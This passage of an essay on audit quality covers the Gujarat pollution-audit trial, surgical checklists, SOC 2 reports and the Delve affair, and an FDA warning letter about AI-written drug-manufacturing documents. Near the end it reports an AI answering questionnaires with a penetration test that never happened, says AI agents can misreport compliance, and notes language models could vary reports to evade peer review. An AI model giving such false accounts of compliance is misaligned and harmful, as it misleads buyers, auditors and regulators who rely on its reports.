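Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because nobody used the results. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the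 archives", according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 plants into a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
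- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They arranged back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

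The researchers scored each auditor's accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from each of the auditor's readings. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks for that pollutant, to put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the scores for water and for air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

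Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules. The researchers had not warned the auditors of these plants about back-checks, and they did not pass the results to the regulator. They could then compare the emissions auditors reported with the emissions actually leaving the chimneys in both groups of plants.

### Readings just under the limit

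The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

| Plants with particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show the same cluster. They found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports, and they also found more plants with very low readings. The cluster would have appeared in the back-checks too if plants had cleaned their gases just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met. It seems that some auditors had written down a safe number without measuring, and so missed the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

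Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant under the old rules was 29 percentage points higher than the share the back-checks found. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster in the table shows.

The improvement does not seem to have come from better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The firms had the same staff and equipment for both groups of plants, which were similar because the researchers had assigned them at random.

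### Cleaner water, but not clearly cleaner air

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, gives this as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. But the improvement came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

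The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The same plants had polluted heavily before, which gave the researchers reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from plants far above them. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or had its electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate reports would probably have changed very little.

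The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. At the same time, they ran another experiment in which the regulator inspected some plants more often. According to their grant report, published by Grantome, this was a costly way to reduce pollution, because officials had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

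### How far the result reaches

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than those chosen and paid by the firms they audit. He called the old system a straw man and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small engineering works. The direction of the result was predictable, but Duflo and colleagues could not name any market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. Even if they missed some exceptions, the old system was close to normal practice worldwide, including in Karachi. The trial also measured how much the plants responded, which was harder to predict.

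The experiment can't show which of the four changes made the difference, because every treated plant got all of them. There is some evidence about accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an unmonitored auditor could pocket the money. With random assignment alone, an auditor could still take a bribe.

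The experiment is good evidence that incentives can turn a paper audit into a substantive check when a second person can measure the same thing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the back-checks made substance observable, so the researchers could pay for it. Engineers could use the same method to check much of what went wrong at Ali Enterprises. A second inspector arriving unannounced ten days after the first could have counted the extinguishers and tried the doors.

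The method is much weaker where there is no good measurement to repeat. If an auditor asks workers whether they feel free to join a union, and their manager has told them what to answer, a second auditor will hear the same answer and both auditors will look accurate. Paying auditors to agree with each other then rewards them for a shared mistake, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to apply the scheme to AI auditors. The Gujarat experiment can't show what better incentives would achieve in such a case. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

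### The reform without the back-checks

The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012, and after a delay for court approval it took effect across Gujarat in early 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019 the regulator had not yet introduced the on-site back-checks, which required someone to visit a factory with measuring equipment. Its officials scrutinised the auditors' reports instead, according to 3ie. A former official said that only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead.

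The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, later examined the scheme. Its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The chimney readings in these reports did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total pollution, and five of those did so incorrectly. Noise was measured only during the day, although the limits differ at night. The national auditor concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", partly because the public could not see the reports.

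A back-check would investigate these mismatches, but they don't show that the auditors lied, since pollution varies from day to day. They also don't show that the reform failed, because the chapter does not compare the reports with earlier ones and many of the units were much larger than the plants in the experiment. The regulator had few people to do back-checks. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of its posts, leaving it with 505, although the number of industries it supervised had more than tripled since 2008.

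Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of Gujarat's scheme, but in 2019 they still let firms certify their own compliance once a year.

In August 2025 India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a profession of registered environmental auditors. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the rules provide for assigning auditors at random but do not require anyone to publish the audit reports. They also bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit. However, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies may hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines.

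If an auditor's findings conflict with a government officer's, the officer's report prevails. This rule could help check the auditors' work if officers regularly repeated the measurements. But in March 2025 almost half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so most plants may have no second measurement to compare with the auditor's.

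## The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud at every operation. It is probably the strongest case for checklists in any field, but one large mandate to use it seems to have achieved little.

The team pauses three times. At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist check that the patient has confirmed their identity, the procedure and its site, and has consented. They also check for allergies, a difficult airway and a risk of heavy blood loss, and make sure that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. At the "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns,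 and someone confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete and that any specimen is labelled correctly. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

A list this short leaves the team time to carry out each item properly. Nearly every item concerns something that people in the room can see or already know, and if something has been missed, they can often fix it at once, for example by giving an antibiotic before the incision. The list also makes them talk to each other, so a nurse who has read the consent form can correct a surgeon who names the wrong knee. In Gujarat, researchers had to send a second engineer to the factory to get that kind of check, but an operating team already has several people in the room.

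### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues designed the checklist and reported its first large test in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). They worked with hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms and enrolled every patient aged 16 or over who had surgery there, except heart surgery. They compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from after, following them in hospital for up to 30 days.

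Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, though the change was statistically significant at only three. The overall result stayed significant when the researchers left out any one hospital.

They also tracked six safety measures, such as counting the sponges and giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% before the checklist to 57% afterwards. The checklist led three hospitals to give antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays are common.

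At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got their antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The better use of antibiotics could easily explain that fall. The result at one of the richer hospitals is harder to explain. Its teams carried out all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new briefings may have caused the fall, but nobody measured how well teams held them. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

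A before-and-after design can't settle this, because it has no comparison hospitals to show what would have happened anyway. Haynes and his colleagues kept the study to less than a year to limit the effect of long-term trends. People may also take more care when they know that researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the staff knew about the study either way. Before introducing the checklist, each lead investigator also received a list of their hospital's weak points, so the hospitals got more help than the checklist alone.

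In January 2009, the month the results came out, Britain's National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to use the checklist for every surgical patient by February 2010, according to the BMJ's *Follow surgical checklists and take time out, especially in a crisis*.

### Ontario's mandate

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report the percentage of operations in which they used a surgical checklist, and published the figures. Hospitals typically appointed a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to decide whether the team had completed the list. Hospitals reported 92% compliance in the spring of 2010 and never less than 98% after that.

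Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records to compare patient outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced. They studied more than 200,000 operations, taking a three-month period before each hospital introduced the checklist and another starting three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

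Urbach and his colleagues argued that a lack of statistical power could not explain why they failed to reproduce the large effects in earlier studies. They were right about large effects, because their 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes anything like the halving in the eight hospitals. But it doesn't exclude a smaller benefit. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months across the province, which would easily justify the short conversation the checklist requires.

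Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because about 61% of them had day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant on its own. The two studies' results differ more on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at those four hospitals. Urbach and his colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which they accepted are less reliable than following patients or reading their charts.

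Critics also thought the study had ended too soon for teams to get used to the checklist. This objection is weaker, because Urbach and his colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and Haynes and his colleagues had started collecting their second set of data in the first week of use.

The most important dispute was over whether Ontario's teams had really used the checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, doubted the hospitals' figures, and The Hospitalist reported his doubts under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and his colleagues accepted that poor use might explain their result. But they said their study was a fair test of how much patients benefit from such a policy, because Ontario had introduced the checklist much as the WHO recommended and as many other places had.

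They cited a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the checklist, and did not fall among the rest. Urbach and his colleagues suspected that selection explained much of the difference. A team is more likely to skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily, and that patient is also more likely to die.

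### Scotland and South Carolina

Two later studies of whole populations found large benefits. Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, examined 6.8 million surgical admissions between 2000 and 2014. The share of patients who died in hospital had hardly changed before 2008. It then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were adopting the checklist, and more slowly afterwards. By 2014 it was 0.46%, more than a third below the 0.72% projected from the earlier trend.

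Ramsay and his colleagues found no such improvement among patients who had no operation, so better hospital care in general can't easily explain the fall, but another change that affected only surgery could. The national programme included nine practices besides the checklist, though none of them was aimed specifically at surgical patients. The researchers accept that data of this kind can't establish a cause.

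Every hospital in South Carolina could join a voluntary checklist programme, and 14 had completed it by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares them with the state's 44 other hospitals. Among inpatients at the 14, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the others, it went from 3.50% to 3.71%, not a significant change. The study reports a 22% difference between the groups.

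This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began. But the hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish. A hospital whose managers had the energy to complete a long programme may also have been improving its surgery in other ways.

The checklist's designers also helped produce both results. Haynes and Atul Gawande, another of the 2009 authors, helped write the Scottish study, and Ariadne Labs, which Gawande directed, helped run the South Carolina programme. The findings may still be right, but independent confirmation would be useful.

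Recent reviews are favourable but add little evidence. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) links checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025) includes studies selected partly by citation count, which favours famous results such as the 2009 one. Both are narrative reviews, which depend more on their authors' judgement than systematic reviews do.

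Together, the studies make it likely that the checklist saves lives where teams use it well, but the number is quite uncertain. They don't support the idea that a hospital benefits just by reporting that it uses the list.

### What a tick records

Records of checklist use are a poor guide to what happens in the operating room. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but trained observers who watched 854 cases in ten hospitals found that teams often did not fully follow it (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012) reports that teams in one American city covered about 7 of 11 items at the time out. Salgado, Barber and Danic judged from audio recordings that teams carried out the checklist with precision 73.6% of the time.

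The gap widens when observers assess whether a team checked every item properly. At one group of hospitals, staff held 99% of their time outs and sign outs, but properly checked every item in only 13% of the time outs and 3% of the sign outs. A form that recorded only whether the pause took place would have shown nearly full compliance.

Even a complete time out can fail if people don't listen. In a study of 1,800 operations on children, surgeons deliberately gave wrong information, such as the wrong name, allergy or side of the body, in 120 randomly chosen time outs, while a medical student secretly noted whether anyone objected. Colleagues pointed out only 54% of the mistakes. That makes the check well worth having, but nobody could tell from completion records how many mistakes went unchallenged.

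There is some evidence that this difference in quality matters. Periop Leader, a publication for operating-room managers, summarises an analysis of 591 cases that scored teams on adherence to the checklist items and on completing them purposefully. Adherence was about 96% whether or not the operation later ran into a delay, but purposeful completion was 77% in the cases with delays and 81% in those without. The difference is small, and the delays, usually caused by missing or broken equipment, are a much milder outcome than deaths.

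### Why the nurse ticks the box

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that colleagues marked it complete when it wasn't.

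An Ontario surgeon said that if a nurse records that the team did not complete the checklist, her manager will ask why the operation went ahead. She often can't make the surgeon come back for the final discussion, and some nurses told the researchers that they found it hard to speak up. A nurse can avoid trouble by falsely recording the checklist as complete, since the record doesn't show whether anyone asked each question. Another surgeon said that his hospital treated the list as complete if the team had done some part of it.

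As the WHO designed it, the checklist passes the test of a useful form because a team has to do much of the real work to answer the questions aloud. Ontario's compliance figure added a second form, which a nurse could fill in even if the team had done none of that work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the province rewarded the ticked box because it couldn't observe the conversation. Teams can then gradually stop doing the checks properly, which is policy–practice decoupling, while reported compliance stays at 98% or more and gives nobody a reason to investigate.

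The interviews can't show how common this was. The researchers invited more than 900 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger complaints than most. Many interviewees also described benefits, including better use of antibiotics and fewer mislabelled specimens.

### What the better programmes did

Scotland also made the checklist compulsory and counted how often teams used it, so neither a mandate nor a completion figure is enough to make a checklist fail. But local nurses and doctors led its introduction there, hospitals trained their staff, and people from across the country met twice a year to compare methods. Teams could also see charts of each operating theatre's record. Nearly all Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require team training before it began publishing figures. Ramsay and his colleagues did not measure how well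 Scottish teams performed the checklist, so it is plausible but unproven that the support those teams received explains the different results.

The South Carolina programme came closer to checking the substance. It had twelve steps, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*. Hospitals adapted the list to local needs, tried it on a small scale, and then had people observe and coach the teams using it. If a surgeon mumbles through the time out, an observer can address it the same day.

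The obstacles to completing a checklist can be ordinary, as they were at one children's hospital. Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014), in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, found that teams there used the checklist at acceptable rates but did badly at covering every item. According to ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, the hospital had expected the surgeon to run the checklist but had never specified the surgeon's role. The hospital involved staff in adapting the list, defined each item and standardised how teams went through it. Over two years, adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations.

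ECRI (2016) describes a children's hospital where a similar rise, from 30% in 2011 to 95% in 2015, came with more frequent "good catches", events that could have harmed a patient but didn't, through luck or intervention. Staff who pay more attention to safety may also report more of these events, so the increase may partly reflect better reporting. Still, it is harder to record caught problems out of habit than to tick boxes. In the American city where teams covered about 7 of 11 items, the time outs revealed a problem in 7% of cases and prevented one operation on the wrong part of the body.

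Adapting the list can also undermine it. Many of the Canadian staff whom Gagliardi and her colleagues interviewed had altered it to suit their routines, for example by changing who had to be present or letting people do parts of it outside the operating room. These changes made the list easier to complete, but could remove the conversation between the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses. A hospital can safely drop an item about equipment it doesn't own, but holding the time out without the surgeon probably makes it much weaker.

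Extra checks don't always become safety clutter or make people tire of the checks they already do. *No signs of check-list fatigue*, a 2023 study of three hospitals, followed surgical teams that added a short briefing in the middle of operations. The average share of compulsory items they covered in their existing time out rose from 94% to 97%. These teams were already doing the time out well, and the new briefing gave them another chance to talk about the patient.

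## Security certificates and machine-written compliance documents

A hospital that wants to keep patient records with an outside software company can't easily inspect that company's security. Buyers in this position, especially in the United States, often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The software company hires an accounting firm to examine its security and report what it finds. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, sets the standards for these examinations.

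A SOC 2 report is a licensed accountant's opinion on one company's own controls. It may cover any of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. Many people call the report a certificate. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, rejects the word in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, because it implies that every company passed the same test. She says the report should give as much assurance as a financial audit.

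The accountant attests that the controls are "suitably designed and operating effectively", in the words of Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Suppose a company promises to close an employee's accounts within a day of their leaving. To judge the design, the accountant asks whether the procedure would achieve this if staff followed it. To judge the operation, she picks a sample from the list of people who left in the past six months and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. A Type I report covers only the design, on a single date, so a company can get one before any employee has left. A Type II report covers both design and operation, over a period of months.

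The company writes the description of its system, signs a statement that the description is accurate, and lists its controls, often with a consultant's help. The accountant must design the tests and write the results and the overall opinion herself. The company pays her, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors.

Few buyers seem to read the report closely. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand it and move on once they have it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article by the law firm Jackson Lewis, warns that organisations may accept reports without asking which systems the accountant examined, or how. These are impressions from people in the trade and don't show how common the habit is. But a purchasing officer has little to gain from reading a long technical document that might delay a purchase her colleagues want. If hackers later break into the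 vendor, she can show that she asked for the report.

### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of its clients that an internal spreadsheet linking to their draft reports had been open to the public. Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was real. The following March, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer from one client company working with people at others, published an analysis of the drafts, *Delve*. The writer alleged that the start-up wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them with little or no checking.

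DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 drafts for particular sentences and found one about security software on the company's devices in 493 of them. That is the best-known figure from the analysis, though WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes it more broadly, as the number of near-identical reports. An ungrammatical sentence about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. According to DeepDelver, each client supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and everything else came from a template.

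A more serious allegation is that some clients' drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final verdict before those clients had supplied their descriptions, diagrams or signatures.

All 259 Type II drafts gave the same reasons for not testing four controls: no security incidents, no cyber incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. One of the four controls was that the company held cyber insurance. An auditor can test that by asking for the policy, even if there have been no incidents.

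The results are also implausible as a set. If each company had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change among its key staff, and the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about two in a million. Even if each had a 99% chance, it would be only about 7%.

These were drafts, however, and an auditor could have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing. An investigator could check whether this happened by comparing the drafts with the final reports and examining the auditors' working papers.

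The writer also described going through the process as a client. Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 with another standard and a penetration test (an attempt by specialists to break into a system) included. The writer's company accepted ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and adopted ten default risks as its risk assessment. It could publish a web page presenting itself as fully secure before it had done any work. The writer has first-hand knowledge of the process but is not a disinterested source. The writer admits that the company knew its new policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway because it lacked the time to rewrite them.

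### Delve's answer

Delve denied issuing reports, fake or otherwise, in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that its software collects evidence and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It also said that auditors supply the templates and that similar wording is to be expected when many companies adopt the same controls. It described its board minutes and policies as starting points for clients to edit.

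Templates explain a good deal of the similarity. Two companies that both encrypt their laptops could honestly describe it in the same sentence, and an auditor could run the same test on both. A shared template is a much weaker explanation for identical results, and the response did not explain why unfinished drafts already contained conclusions. Delve says clients received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested anything, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the auditors did afterwards.

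A couple of weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, struck a different tone in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and wrote that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. This isn't an admission of fraud, but it suggests that the problems went beyond similar wording. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences and stealing its data for a smear campaign. If he is right, there is reason to question the source's motives, but that doesn't change what the drafts contained.

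### What followed

Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, asked the company to leave its programme around 3 April 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by a privacy-software firm that also promotes one of Delve's competitors. The request came within days of a second post in which DeepDelver accused Delve of passing off another start-up's open-source software as its own. Delve replied that the licence allowed commercial use and that it had substantially rebuilt the software. A leaked message attributed to Y Combinator's chief executive referred to broken trust between founders, so Y Combinator's decision is not a finding about the audits. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms.

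In early April, Captain Compliance knew of no confirmed lawsuit or regulatory action. WeMoral mentions a class action, which remains unconfirmed. The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The AICPA promises to act against any members who failed to follow professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether the audits were genuine.

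Accountants had complained about cheap SOC 2 reports before the affair. In February 2026 Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers would be identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said mid-sized accounting firms faced intense pressure on fees. Both men work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain, but O'Brien's claim is easy to test by comparing reports.

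The AICPA adopted much the same test. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine samples of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its examinations suspiciously quickly, or shows other signs of risk, reviewers may now compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work breached professional standards.

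A sample of five reports is enough to catch a firm that copies everything. It also lets reviewers compare reports, which buyers usually can't do because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a buyer normally sees one vendor's at a time. But a firm could evade this check by using a language model to produce five differently worded reports in a few minutes. A reviewer could guard against this by repeating a few of the reported tests on the client's own systems, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

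The AICPA is also revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the public can comment on new criteria until 15 January 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November the institute proposed changes to the criteria for describing a company's system. Better criteria will help accountants who carry out the examination, but they will do little about any accountants who sign a report without examining the company.

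### An AI agent and a drug factory

In October 2025 inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan. The firm made homeopathic products, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. It told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, its procedures and its master production records, which set out how to make each product.

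In its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA faults the firm for not reviewing these documents. Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. When the inspectors raised this, the firm said it had not known about the legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

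The inspectors also found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened straight from the manufacturing area to the outside. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It would have been breaking the law no matter who had written its procedures, and the inspectors could see some of the worst problems without reading any documents. The firm stopped production, but some of its products were still on the market.

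Manufacturing Chemist (2026) describes the letter as probably the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation. The FDA does not forbid using AI to write such documents, as a lawyer pointed out in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent writes. This will work only if the reviewer knows what the documents ought to contain. Someone who has never heard of process validation could read every page carefully and not notice that it was missing. The FDA's advice to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation seems more likely to help.

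The letter also criticises Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the suppliers' own test results. Under American drug rules, a manufacturer that relies on these certificates must periodically check that the supplier's testing is reliable. A software buyer could treat SOC 2 reports the same way, by occasionally testing one of a vendor's claims for itself.

### When documents cost almost nothing

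A long and detailed set of procedures used to be some evidence of care, because somebody had to spend weeks writing it. The writing was easier for a company that followed the procedures, because it could describe what it already did instead of inventing something. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal, following Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A signal is informative if sending it is so much harder for those who lack the quality it indicates that most of them don't bother.

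Suppose that half of all vendors are careful about security, and that every careful vendor produces a good set of documents. Inventing a convincing set costs a careless vendor $30,000 in staff time, so only one in ten does it. A buyer who receives good documents can then be about 91% sure that the vendor is careful. If the cost of inventing them falls to $100, every careless vendor will do it, and the buyer's confidence will fall to 50%, the same as before she read the documents.

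Templates had already made compliance documents easy to produce, and DeepDelver complained that Delve's product contained very little AI. Language models can also fit each document to the company's name, industry and software, which removes the sameness that made templates recognizable. Honest companies benefit too. A small firm with good security but no compliance staff can now easily describe what it does, though the buyer can't tell its documents from invented ones.

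Asking for more documents doesn't solve this. Some customers of the DeepDelver writer's company wanted more than a SOC 2 report and sent security questionnaires. Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions, drawing on the company's inaccurate policies, so its answers described a 200-hour penetration test that had never happened. Kaushik cited the same 70% as evidence that the product worked. The company lost several deals when buyers asked for the evidence behind the answers, such as the penetration test report.

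Someone could also use a language model to forge a penetration test report, so a careful buyer would contact the testers directly or ask the vendor to demonstrate a control live. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a board met by talking to two of its members separately.

### Fewer breaches, or only more reports?

Neither Pawlicki nor Linton offers figures showing that companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches. A simple comparison of breach rates would not show whether the reports help. Companies that seek a report often hold other firms' sensitive data, which attracts attackers, and they may be better at detecting breaches. They may also have been better run to begin with.

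In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with privacy seals from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. He argued that an easily obtained seal appeals most to sites that have trouble earning trust any other way. A proper SOC 2 examination demands far more than those seals did, but that difference disappears if the accountant signs without testing.

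Continuous automated testing checks security more directly. Instead of collecting a screenshot from each employee once a year, software can read the settings on every laptop each day and flag any that is not encrypted. This covers all the machines rather than a sample, and makes it harder to tidy up for the auditor's visit, as managers in Karachi allegedly did with their fire extinguishers. The accountants who criticise the tool vendors accept that connecting directly to a client's systems can improve on screenshots and spreadsheets.

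Most of the numbers in its favour come from vendors. Delve claimed more than 120 automated integrations and subservices in March 2026 and more than 600 automated tests in April, while DeepDelver alleged that most of the integrations were only places to upload screenshots. Even if Delve's figures are right, they don't show how many faults the tests found or whether anyone fixed them. Software also can't detect whether a manager read a list of who has access to customer data before approving it, and it can check only the systems the company has connected.

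An auditor can check whether the automation works by planting a fault. She could have the company turn off encryption on a spare laptop without telling the security team, then see whether an alert appears and how long the staff take to act on it. Since AI agents can misreport their own compliance, she should inspect the laptop herself to confirm that encryption is back on.

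## Audits of hiring and forensic software

SOC 2 reports are confidential, but employers in New York City have to publish a summary of bias audits of the hiring software they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023 after two delays, was the first law to require such audits of commercial software.

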